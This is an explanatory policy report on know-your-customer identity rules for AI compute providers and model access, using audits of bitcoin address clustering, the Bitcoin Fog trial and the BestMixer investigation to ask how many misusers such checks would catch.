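# What crypto forensics reveals about know-your-customer rules for AI compute

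## Identity checks for AI compute and why cryptocurrency is a useful comparison

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a business to establish who its customers are, keep records about them and watch for warning signs. Banks have worked under versions of such rules since the 1970s, and cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap digital coins for ordinary money or other coins, have done so for more than a decade. Since 2021, US officials and legislators have tried to extend the requirement to companies that rent out computing power for AI, and some AI companies have started checking their users' identities voluntarily.

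Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI are meant to make it harder to do harm by removing anonymity. Whether they work depends mostly on what share of the people who misuse AI they would catch, and how many innocent customers they would catch as well. No KYC rule for AI has run long enough to tell. Cryptocurrency has a much longer record with a similar problem, because its customers use pseudonyms and have tools for hiding, and businesses have a duty to identify them.

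A KYC rule for AI could apply to compute providers, which rent out the hardware used to train or run AI models, or to model access, meaning the use of a finished model through an account or a programming interface. The two kinds of customer are very different. A company that trains a large model rents thousands of chips for weeks or months under a contract, while a person who wants help with a phishing email needs an account and perhaps a credit card. Anybody can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without an account at its maker, so someone who owns suitable hardware can avoid both checks.

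### What banks have to do

In finance, checking a customer's identity, usually with an identity document and often a live selfie, is only the first step in KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of financial institutions. They must run a customer identification programme, assess risks, examine riskier customers more closely and keep monitoring all customers. They must also identify the "beneficial owners" of a corporate customer, the people who really own or control it, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which enforces the rules.

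The early history is not encouraging. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across days and accounts to stay under the limit. Lawyers call this structuring, and Congress eventually made it a separate crime. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, gave customers another way to keep their names out of a bank's files.

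KYC is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite a LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. LexisNexis sells compliance tools, so its estimate may be too high.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute providers

Egan and Heim credit Microsoft with an earlier call for KYC for AI, but they worked out in some detail what a compute provider would have to do.

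Their scheme starts with a threshold, so that most customers never notice it. The measure is the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's rented chips can perform. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work this out from their own invoices without looking at anybody's code or data:

total operations ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds rented

A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, rented for thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds), can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly an eighth of outside estimates for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at about the GPT-4 level, which at the time would have covered only a handful of models. Providers would watch for customers approaching the threshold and put them through KYC before they crossed it.

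A customer above the threshold would give the provider roughly the information a bank asks of a company: its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, and a list of directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, the provider would also collect full names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government ID number. The provider would check all this against government registries, ask for a general description of what the computing power was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

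Then come the warning signs, which would oblige the provider to report a customer to the government:

- the customer appears on a US sanctions list, or on the Entity List of foreign organisations that face export restrictions
- its owners, board, managers, internet addresses or data traffic point strongly to a country of concern
- nobody can tell where its money comes from
- it asks for far more computing power than current cutting-edge models need

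Providers would also monitor usage. If a customer said it would only run a finished model but its chip activity looked like training, that would warrant further checks.

Egan and Heim acknowledged several weaknesses. A customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, partly because some providers sell "confidential" computing, which prevents them from seeing what the customer does. A customer could also split one large training job into pieces that each fall below the threshold, perhaps across several providers, much as bank depositors split up their deposits. Providers would have to share information to notice this, and US antitrust law may restrict how much competitors can share.

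The larger limitation is that the scheme deliberately excludes smaller models, including some that had already raised concerns about biochemical weapons and hacking, because a threshold low enough to include them would cover too much to be useful. The scheme could therefore detect a foreign military's front company training a frontier model, but it would do almost nothing to catch a fraudster who uses a chatbot.

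### The American rules from 2021 to 2026

The first US attempt to require identity checks for cloud customers arose from concern about hackers. In January 2021, near the end of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The order followed the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers linked to Russia got into US government networks (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). The effort stalled under President Biden amid objections from industry, but his Executive Order 14110 revived it in October 2023 because of a new concern, the use of rented computing power to train powerful AI.

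In January 2024, Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs its export controls. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal has no size threshold for identity checks. US providers of raw computing power would have to check every foreign customer, including people on free trials. They would collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet, and log the internet address and time of each access to the account. They would then check documents or other evidence until they could form a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was, and keep the records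 for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers would have to do the same. A separate part of the proposal would require reports when foreign customers trained large AI models.

The rule no longer applied to an account once the provider had determined that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. It therefore did not cover Americans who misused compute, or foreigners who managed to pass as Americans.

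Commerce hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but did not. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's order, which had provided part of the proposal's legal basis. There has been no sign of a final version since.

A text dated 11 January 2026 from Congressman Josh Gottheimer, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would give Commerce 180 days to issue regulations much like the ones it had shelved. Cloud companies would have to verify foreign customers and alert the intelligence agencies if one had ties to a "specified foreign entity", a category from the tax code. Commerce would also have to report to Congress every year on what percentage of customers were such entities, what percentage of those had malicious intent, and how it determined this. Nobody currently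 publishes those figures, and any estimate of how well KYC works needs something like them. The text leaves the bill number blank and has not become law.

By June Gottheimer had turned to a milder bill, introduced with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. The law now generally forbids companies to give customers' content or records to the government, so a provider that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk. Moolenaar says in the same release that the bill "will require" companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, but the mechanism the release describes is voluntary reporting,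 and the bill's official title refers only to "exceptions for notifications" to the government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) went to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June as H.R. 9546. There is no sign that it has moved since, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The rules that did take effect came through export controls. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did not treat renting them out as an export. The Commerce Department took that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access, according to Crowell &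 Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was awaiting action there, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the public is still commenting. It took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for indirect ownership. Data centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial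 recommender systems, such as the ones online shops use, are exempt.

"Large" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, counts as about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together. This blocks one easy form of structuring, though a customer who spreads its work across unrelated providers might still stay under the threshold at each.

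Of these measures, only the November rule is in force in December 2026. It concerns only whether a company from a listed country is behind a customer. It does not apply to a lone criminal who rents eight chips, or to accounts at AI companies.

### Checks that AI companies run on their own

AI companies set their own identity checks for access to their models. OpenAI, for example, introduced organisation verification in April 2025. Developers who want to use its most advanced models through the API may have to show a government ID on behalf of their organisation, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

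Anthropic began checking the identity of some users of its Claude models in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. They must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, not a scan, screenshot or digital ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and holds the images, which Anthropic can consult when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. The check usually takes less than five minutes, and users who fail can try again.

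Anthropic may still ban users after they pass verification, for reasons that include repeated violations of its usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported country. This makes sense, since a genuine passport doesn't show what its holder plans to do. The page has no figures for how many users are asked to verify their identity, how many fail, or how many give up.

Anthropic also runs a tiered Cyber Verification Program, expanded in October 2026, for security professionals whose legitimate work triggers its safeguards against hacking. In this programme, as in OpenAI's, users who identify themselves get access to more capabilities, while others can keep using the ordinary product. This kind of check may keep the most dangerous capabilities away from anonymous users, but it won't identify anyone who is content with the ordinary version.

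### Predictions about who would be caught

Supporters have made large claims. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, predicts that under the Act "foreign adversaries can no longer reach controlled American technology" that they are not allowed to buy. Commerce's announcement of its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), similarly says the aim is to ensure that nobody can get around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule itself is worded more carefully, and its stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models.

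The doubts are mainly about information. Allison and Triolo noted that cloud companies can see a customer's name and heavy usage, but would have to rely on the customer's own word for much of the rest, such as its safety testing and its history of security breaches. They thought it unclear whether the data would let officials judge risks at all. They also expected privacy complaints from allies, and reported that French AI experts had already warned their president about the plan. As for who would feel the rule, they passed on the argument open to US officials: at first, only a handful of foreign companies rich enough to train the most advanced models. (They also thought that complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to derail the rule. It never arrived, for whatever reason.)

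None of these predictions includes an estimate of how many people would evade the rules. Supporters write as if the rules would catch nearly everyone, and critics doubt the quality of the data. Making an estimate requires a case where businesses have had to identify their customers for years, some of those customers tried hard to hide, and someone later found out the truth.

### Why cryptocurrency offers such a case

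Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, has run since 2009 on a public ledger. The ledger lists every payment ever made, and anyone can read it. Thousands of computers keep copies. Payments go between addresses, which are strings of letters and digits that a user's software generates for free. Addresses have no names attached, and one person can have thousands of them. The ledger therefore shows how much one address paid another and when, but not who controls either address.

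Investigators usually learn the name behind a bitcoin address from an exchange. Few people accept bitcoin for expenses such as rent, so most people who receive a lot of it eventually want ordinary money. An exchange under a KYC rule keeps a copy of the customer's passport with the addresses that sent the coins, so an investigator who traces stolen coins to the exchange can demand the customer's name. Proposals for AI rest on much the same hope that a misuser will have to go through some business that knows who they are.

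Investigators trace coins through chain analysis, which means inferring from the ledger which addresses belong together and who controls them. The first step, clustering, groups addresses that seem to have the same owner. The best-known method looks for single payments that draw on several addresses. Whoever makes such a payment normally needs the secret keys to all of those addresses, so they probably belong to the same person or service. The second step, attribution, identifies the cluster's owner. For example, an investigator might buy something small from an illegal market and watch which cluster receives the money.

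Both steps can go wrong. For example, several strangers can agree to combine their payments into one transaction, and the clustering method will then treat them as one owner. Measuring how often such mistakes happen requires ground truth, meaning records that show the real owner, such as the customer database on a server that police have seized.

People who want to break the trail can use a mixer, a service or program that takes in coins from many customers and pays out different ones. Suppose ten people each pay in one coin, and each later collects one coin at a fresh address. Somebody reading the ledger has a one-in-ten chance of matching a given payment in to the right payment out. But if one customer pays in 3.7182 coins and collects almost exactly that amount an hour later, the match is easy. How well a mixer hides someone therefore depends a lot on how that person uses it. When the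 authorities shut a mixer down, its customers may stop, or they may just switch to another one. This switching is called displacement, and it is an obvious worry for AI as well.

Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because, unlike AI, it has a long record in which some of the answers are known. One limit of the comparison is that nobody keeps a public ledger of AI use.

### Measuring how well a check works

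"Accuracy" can refer to several measures, and it is easy to quote whichever looks best. Coverage, or recall, is the share of true cases that a method finds. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.

Some invented figures show how far apart these can be. Say a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are misusers. A check flags 80 of the 100, and also flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,999 people. Coverage is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%, and both sound good. But the provider now has 10,079 flagged customers, of whom 80 are guilty, so precision is about 0.8%. In general, with c for coverage, f for the false-positive rate and p for the proportion of customers who are misusers:

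precision = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

If one customer in a hundred were a misuser, the same check would have a precision of about 45%. So the check's precision in one group of customers is a poor estimate of its precision in a group where misuse is rarer, even if its error rates are the same in both.

Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure because a company that counts its banned accounts still doesn't know how many misusers it missed. This makes ground truth important, such as a seized server that lists every customer, including those no investigator had found.

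A single coverage figure can also mislead, because people differ in how hard they try to hide. It helps to separate three types:

- A careless misuser makes no effort at all. They sign up under their own name and pay with their own card.
- An inconsistent misuser hides most of the time but leaves at least one usable trace. They might disguise their location for fifty logins and forget on the fifty-first.
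- A sophisticated misuser hides every time and can pay for false, borrowed or stolen access.

Overall coverage is the average across these types, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of misusers are careless, 30% inconsistent and 10% sophisticated, and that a check catches 90%, 50% and 10% of them respectively. It then catches 70% of misusers overall but misses 90% of the sophisticated ones. Whether 70% is a good result depends on who does the damage. It might be excellent for petty fraud, but if the fear is a single group with the patience to build a weapon, the 10% catch rate for sophisticated misusers matters far more.

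The types describe how people behave, not how skilled they are at the crime itself, so a brilliant hacker who pays for an AI account with a personal credit card counts as careless.

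## Audits of cryptocurrency tracing against seized and official records

Most bitcoin tracing relies on the rule of thumb that addresses which pay together in a transaction have the same owner. Analysts call this the multi-input or co-spend heuristic. For years, outsiders had almost no reliable records to test it against. Police have since seized the records of several illegal services, and some European authorities now require legal services to report their addresses. Researchers have checked tracing against these records, with results that ranged from very good to poor, depending largely on what they tested and how they counted.

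### Grouping addresses that pay together

Suppose Alice owns addresses A, B and C, and Bob owns D and E. Alice has 5 coins at A and 4 at B, and she owes Bob 7. Neither address holds enough, so her wallet software empties both. It sends 7 of the 9 coins to Bob's address D and returns the other 2 to Alice as change at a new address, C. (The example ignores transaction fees.) Bob then pays his rent with the 7 coins at D and 3 more he had at E.

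An analyst who sees only the ledger would reason like this:

1. A and B paid together, so they have one owner.
2. D and E paid together, so they have one owner.
3. C has never paid alongside another address, so it stays on its own.

The analyst's clusters contain no errors, but Alice's is missing C. Four pairs of addresses share an owner (A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E), and the analyst has found two of them and no false ones, so coverage is 50% and precision is 100%. If Alice spends C together with A, the analyst can add C to her cluster, so coverage tends to improve as people spend.

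Now suppose Alice and Bob each receive another coin, at A and at E, and take part in a CoinJoin, a joint payment that hides who paid whom. Each person signs only for their own coin, so nobody has to share a secret key. But A and E appear together as payers on the ledger, so the analyst merges A, B, D and E into one cluster. Only two of its six pairs, A–B and D–E, are right, so precision drops to 33%, and coverage is no better than before. Wrongly linking A and E created four wrong pairs because B was already linked to A, and D to E.

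Analysts know about this problem. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023), which sets out the reasoning behind such investigations, advises against using the heuristic on CoinJoins. Analysts can follow that advice only if they recognise the CoinJoins, and some joint payments are built to look ordinary. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong clusters can lead to both false and missed convictions.

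False merges can happen even when no one is hiding. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) describes a case at Mt. Gox, an early exchange that for a time let customers import the secret keys of their own wallets. The exchange could then spend from customers' old addresses alongside its own, and the heuristic produced a single cluster of more than 10 million addresses.

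Harrigan and Fretter mainly wanted to know why such a crude rule worked so well. Bitcoin's inventor had advised people to use a new address for every transaction, but many users and services reused addresses and combined coins they could have kept apart. In the first seven years of the ledger, 1,955 clusters had between a thousand and 10 million addresses each. Together they held 16% of all addresses and received 23% of all payments (strictly, transaction outputs). Anyone who could identify the owners of those clusters knew at least one party to a large share of bitcoin payments. But a service could avoid this by managing its wallets differently. Coinbase, already a major exchange, had no single cluster that covered its dealings with customers.

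In 2015 Jonas Nick, then a master's student at ETH Zürich, ran an early test against real wallet data, using a security flaw in some lightweight wallet software to extract the addresses of 37,585 wallets. On average, the multi-input heuristic could link 69.34% of a wallet's addresses. Because the wallets' owners used an ordinary wallet program, the figure is a reasonable guide to how exposed people are when they take no special care, but not much of a guide to people who are trying to hide.

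### Guessing which payment is the change

Many of the missing addresses, like Alice's C, received change and have not yet been used with another address to make a payment. A change heuristic is a rule for guessing which of a transaction's outputs went back to the sender.

Alice's payment had two outputs, 7 coins and 2 coins. If the 7 were the change, she would have been paying only 2 coins, and either A or B alone would have been enough. The 2 coins are therefore probably the change. People also often pay round sums, so the output with more trailing zeros is more likely to be the payment. Wallet programs differ in the technical details of how they build transactions, and if only one output is later spent in a transaction with the same details as the first, that output is probably the change.

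*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) is the most thorough public test of the clues used to identify change in Bitcoin payments. Möser and Narayanan had no seized records, so they used the ledger to determine which outputs were change. If someone later spends an output together with money from the address that made the payment, this reveals that the output was change. They collected 35.26 million transactions whose change was revealed this way and tested 26 heuristics on them. Most of the heuristics made few mistakes but identified the change in only 10% to 30% of cases. With the false-positive rate held at 0.06%, a machine-learning model that combined the clues found 82% of the change outputs, while a simple vote among the heuristics found about 39%.

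The researchers then applied the model to the rest of the ledger, about 310 million transactions, and merged addresses only when the model's estimated probability was 99% or more. The false-positive rate at that threshold was 0.044%, which would mean well over 100,000 wrong merges across 310 million transactions, and each one can join two large clusters. The process produced a single cluster of 223.9 million addresses that included 113 of the 273 services whose names the researchers knew.

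They fixed most of this with a second rule. If the model predicted with high confidence that one party had paid another, the software treated them as different people and always kept them in separate clusters. The giant cluster disappeared, and only seven cases remained in which two known services had merged. When they relaxed the false-positive rate to 1%, there were 60 such cases. The problem is still unsolved. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tries to detect suspicious merges from the wider pattern of transactions.

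Investigators can also miss payments if they leave change out of their clusters. Using only the multi-input heuristic, Möser and Narayanan estimated that 15 darknet markets (illegal online shops that use anonymity software) had sent 823,839 bitcoins to exchanges. With the improved clusters, the estimate rose by 13.8% to 937,330.

Möser and Narayanan acknowledge that the answers they test against come only from people who eventually revealed links between their addresses by reusing or combining them. Someone who never does either is unlikely to appear in the test, so its accuracy figures apply best to careless and inconsistent users.

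### How a cluster gets a name

An analyst needs outside information about at least one address in a cluster to name it, such as the deposit address that a mixer gives an undercover officer. Chainalysis, the largest company selling such tracing, also uses leaked data, court documents and information from exchanges that share their addresses, according to the advisory firm Stout. Its main product for investigators was Reactor.

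An analyst can name a whole cluster by correctly labeling one address. If the analyst uses one small payment to label a deposit address in a cluster of 50,000, all 50,000 addresses have apparently been identified. But the label is wrong for any address that doesn't belong in the cluster. The accuracy of a named address therefore depends on both the clustering and the label, and an audit of a commercial tool tests the two together.

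### Chainalysis against three seized services

*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) is the best audit so far of a commercial tracing tool. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, had records that the authorities had seized from three illegal services, the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They first interviewed police investigators about how they trace coins, so that the test would resemble real work. They then compared Chainalysis's data with the seized records on which addresses overlapped, how money flowed, and what role each address had played in the service.

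Chainalysis had correctly attributed between 24.54% and 94.85% of the addresses, with fewer than 0.5% false positives. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives rounded figures for each service:

| Service | Type | Addresses found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | Mixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | Darknet market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | Darknet market | 95% | 0.11% |

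Marrinan, a consultant fairly sympathetic to the industry, reads the last column as meaning that at least 99.85% of what was in the tool was right. On that reading, an investigator could be nearly certain that an address labeled "BestMixer" belonged to BestMixer. Investigators could conclude very little from a missing label, since three-quarters of BestMixer's addresses were unlabeled.

Marrinan attributes the gap to Chainalysis's customers. The company sells to police forces, who may have to defend a label in court, so it publishes only what it is very sure of. Its staff may know more about a case than the product shows. A company could find more of BestMixer's addresses by accepting weaker evidence, but it would also attach the name to more innocent people's addresses. Möser and Narayanan faced the same trade-off when they chose how confident their model had to be before it merged two addresses.

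BestMixer's low figure is also to be expected, since it sold concealment. A mixer must be hard to trace to have anything to sell, while a market makes its money from drugs and stolen data and can give little thought to its bitcoin wallet. Still, these results come from one mixer and two markets, and Lubbertsen and colleagues are cautious about extending them. Coverage changed over time and depended heavily on whether Chainalysis had attributed certain key addresses, so one missing link could leave a large part of a service unidentified. When the researchers added a second tracing company, they found it difficult to generalise from the results.

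*Hazy Transparency* (2026, republished by the exchange MEXC), an article by contributors to a court brief against Chainalysis's tools, argues that even the good half of the result is too favorable because all three services were old cases. Chainalysis works closely with police and may have built its tool with knowledge of those cases. Testing a method on cases that informed its design, which statisticians call in-sample testing, usually makes it look better than it will on a new case.

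The objection is fair, but Chainalysis probably didn't just load the seized records into its product, because it would then have found far more than a quarter of the BestMixer addresses. Familiarity might still have improved its results for the two markets or reduced its false positives. A fairer test would record the company's labels before a seizure and compare them with the server's records afterwards.

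The same critics also tested the co-spend heuristic themselves. They took transactions from ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, and rewrote them as if they were bitcoin CoinJoins. The false-positive rate was at least 7% in every pool, and the heuristic missed at least 18% of the true addresses. Both rates were above 50% in four pools. The critics call the test "particularly brutal", because they knew beforehand that the heuristic's assumption didn't hold. The test confirms that the heuristic alone fails on joint payments, but it reveals little about Chainalysis, whose software the critics didn't test.

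### The bare heuristic against European providers' own records

Seized servers are rare, and they all come from criminals. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, instead used lists of addresses that European crypto businesses had to report by law. Austria has such a rule, and *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes the resulting registry, which covers the 12 providers registered with the Austrian regulator at the end of 2024. The registry groups addresses by provider, with the providers' names removed. Because no analyst had to infer these groups, the registry avoids the usual errors of clustering.

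Müller and colleagues tested only the multi-input heuristic and scored it on nine measures. It did well on the easier ones. Among the addresses the businesses had reported, it never merged two different businesses, and it found 71% of the pairs that belonged together. Across whole clusters, including addresses that no business had reported, its precision was 0.36 and its recall (coverage) was 0.44. The heuristic failed almost completely for some businesses.

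One reason for the gap is that counting pairs gives large businesses much more weight. A business with n addresses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many addresses make about a hundred times as many pairs. In an invented example, one business has 10,000 addresses and nine others have 100 each. The heuristic puts 8,500 of the large business's addresses into a single cluster and finds no pairs for the other nine. Coverage in pairs is still 72%, because the large business has about 50 million pairs and the nine small ones have fewer than 45,000 in total. One large service was also responsible for the good result in Müller and colleagues' data.

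The other reason is that the easier measures ignored addresses with no known owner. Say a cluster contains 60 addresses that a business reported and 100 that nobody reported. The cluster is perfect when judged only on the reported addresses. But if the other 100 belong to somebody else, only 37.5% of the cluster is right, and an investigator who seized its coins would mostly be taking other people's money.

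How bad a precision of 0.36 is depends on what the unreported addresses are. A business could have left some of its own addresses off the list, in which case the heuristic was right about them and the true precision is higher. A small firm might also keep its coins with a larger company, and the heuristic would then wrongly attribute the larger company's addresses to the small firm, which would still be a serious error for an investigator. Müller and colleagues conclude that prosecutors and judges must consider which measure and which service an accuracy figure refers to, whether they are using clusters to justify suspicion, freeze coins or prove guilt at trial.

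### Why the two audits seem to disagree

The 2025 and 2026 audits tested different things, so their results do not contradict each other. In 2025, Lubbertsen and colleagues found almost no false positives in a commercial product from Chainalysis, which combines the multi-input heuristic with other heuristics and outside intelligence. Chainalysis also has a strong incentive to leave out doubtful addresses. In 2026, Müller and colleagues tested the heuristic alone, which anybody can run on the public ledger, and found a precision of 0.36.

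The audits also covered different kinds of services. The 2025 audit covered criminal businesses that police had already investigated, while the 2026 audit covered regulated companies. Harrigan and Fretter's example of Coinbase suggests that a legitimate exchange can be hard to cluster even when it isn't trying to hide. For instance, it might keep customers' coins separate for security and so rarely spend them together.

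A share of addresses and a share of pairs are different measures. If a tool finds half of a service's addresses and puts them in one cluster, it has found only about a quarter of the pairs. Subtracting one audit's figure from the other's, or averaging them, would therefore be misleading.

Both results can easily be right. A careful company can start from a mediocre rule, discard doubtful labels, check the rest against other information, and end up nearly always correct about the addresses it labels, while leaving many unlabeled. The worry is investigators who skip those steps. A small police force with free software and no outside intelligence would be closer to the 2026 result than to the 2025 one, as would a compliance officer at an exchange who treated every address in a raw cluster as tainted.

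Under a KYC rule, the two kinds of error affect different people. An exchange unknowingly accepts a criminal's deposit when an address is missed, and questions or locks out an innocent customer when an address is wrongly identified. Chainalysis's customers seem to have had many missed addresses and few wrong ones, at least for the three services that anyone has checked.

### The dispute over tracing evidence in the Bitcoin Fog trial

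Lawyers had been arguing about these error rates before either audit appeared. Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, was arrested in April 2021 and accused of running Bitcoin Fog, one of the longest-running mixers. According to Stout, the mixer had moved more than 1.2 million bitcoins, worth about $400 million at the time. Prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, which had attributed more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog.

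In US federal courts, a judge must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The test, called Daubert after a Supreme Court case, includes whether other scientists have reviewed the method and whether anyone knows its error rate. Judge Randolph Moss held hearings on this question between June and September 2023.

The defence called Reactor "junk science" and argued that it had no peer review and no known error rate. Its expert, Jonelle Still, worked for CipherTrace, a rival tracing company owned by Mastercard. According to Fortune (2024), Still's 41-page report called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete". The expert also pointed out that no standards body oversees tracing companies. The defence wanted its own expert to examine Reactor's source code, and Chainalysis (2023) responded with a proposed court order to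 protect the code.

In February 2024 Mastercard withdrew Still's testimony and told the court that the data behind it was "unverifiable and unauditable", much the same complaint that Still had made about Chainalysis.

The government's experts, one from the FBI and one from Chainalysis, replied that the co-spend heuristic was widely accepted and that anyone could check its results. Investigators had also sent undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog, and these had matched Reactor's attributions.

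Moss sided with the government in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He accepted that some of Reactor's heuristics had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of its error rate. But he found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, "if anything, conservative". He noted that a person with the public ledger, a pad of paper and a pencil could confirm or challenge a cluster, given enough time. The defence could still challenge the evidence before the jury.

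Checking the tracing with pencil and paper can show that the software applied the co-spend rule correctly, but not that the rule was correct for those addresses, because a manual check can't distinguish strangers making a joint payment from a single owner either. The undercover payments are better evidence, since the officers knew where they had sent the money. But those payments directly test only a few addresses, and the other 900,000 or so depend on the clustering.

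Moss seems to have been right, though, that the clustering was "conservative". Lubbertsen and colleagues found the same pattern a year and a half later, and it was most extreme for the only mixer in their sample. The defence was also right that nobody had measured the error rate when Moss ruled, and nobody has published one for Bitcoin Fog since. A court that used the BestMixer figure instead would be assuming that the two mixers were equally easy to cluster, even though they used different software and operated differently.

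The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years. On appeal, his lawyers again attacked the forensic evidence, calling it circumstantial, and challenged the choice of Washington for the trial (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction in September 2026. It found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

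That ruling concerned one defendant and a body of evidence, and it doesn't supply an error rate. *Hazy Transparency* notes that a technique can be good enough to justify a search warrant or a request to an exchange, where it only has to do better than guessing, but still be too weak to support a conviction without other evidence.

### From a named service to a named person

All of these audits measured whether a method could match an address to the service it belonged to, not how often investigators went on to identify a customer. BestMixer's 25% therefore does not mean that a quarter of its customers were caught.

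Someone who used the mixer repeatedly could have had a much higher than 25% chance of being noticed. If each payment went to a different address, and each address independently had a one-in-four chance of being labelled, the chance that at least one of ten payments went to a labelled address would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But the gaps are not independent, because a tool that misses one key address can miss the whole block of addresses behind it, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. Still, repeated use gives a misuser who is not always careful more chances to make a mistake, and someone who paid in only once was more likely to leave no trace in the tool.

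Even a hit shows only that some address sent money to BestMixer, not who the sender was. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* describes a link to an exchange as arguably the most important thing an investigator can learn about a cluster. But the name in the exchange's files is only as reliable as the identity check the customer passed to open the account.

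## A wiretapped mixer and how carefully its customers hid

Investigators can sometimes find a mixer's customer without tracing any coins. Most people reach a mixer through its website, whose server receives the internet address (IP address) each visitor connects from. If that address belongs to a home broadband line, the broadband company usually knows who pays the bill. In 2018 and 2019, Dutch investigators tapped the servers of BestMixer, the mixer for which Chainalysis had labelled only a quarter of the cryptocurrency addresses. Researchers later used the recordings to measure how many customers had hidden their IP addresses, and how consistently.

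### What a centralised mixer knows

BestMixer was a centralised mixer, where a single operator held the customers' coins and mixed them for a fee. Decentralised mixers replace the operator with cryptography. Centralised mixers are easy to use and can handle large sums quickly, but as *zkMixer* (2025) explains, the operator knows every payment in and out, and that knowledge can later be used to undo the mixing.

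Mixers go back to Bitcoin Fog in 2011. According to the IRS's *U.S. obtains legal title to $400 million in assets tied to Helix*, the later Helix handled at least 354,468 bitcoins, and darknet markets could build it into their withdrawal systems. BestMixer opened in May 2018 and guaranteed its customers anonymity. The Dutch Fiscal Intelligence and Investigation Service (FIOD) began investigating it a month later, after a report from the security company McAfee, and seized its six servers on 22 May 2019.

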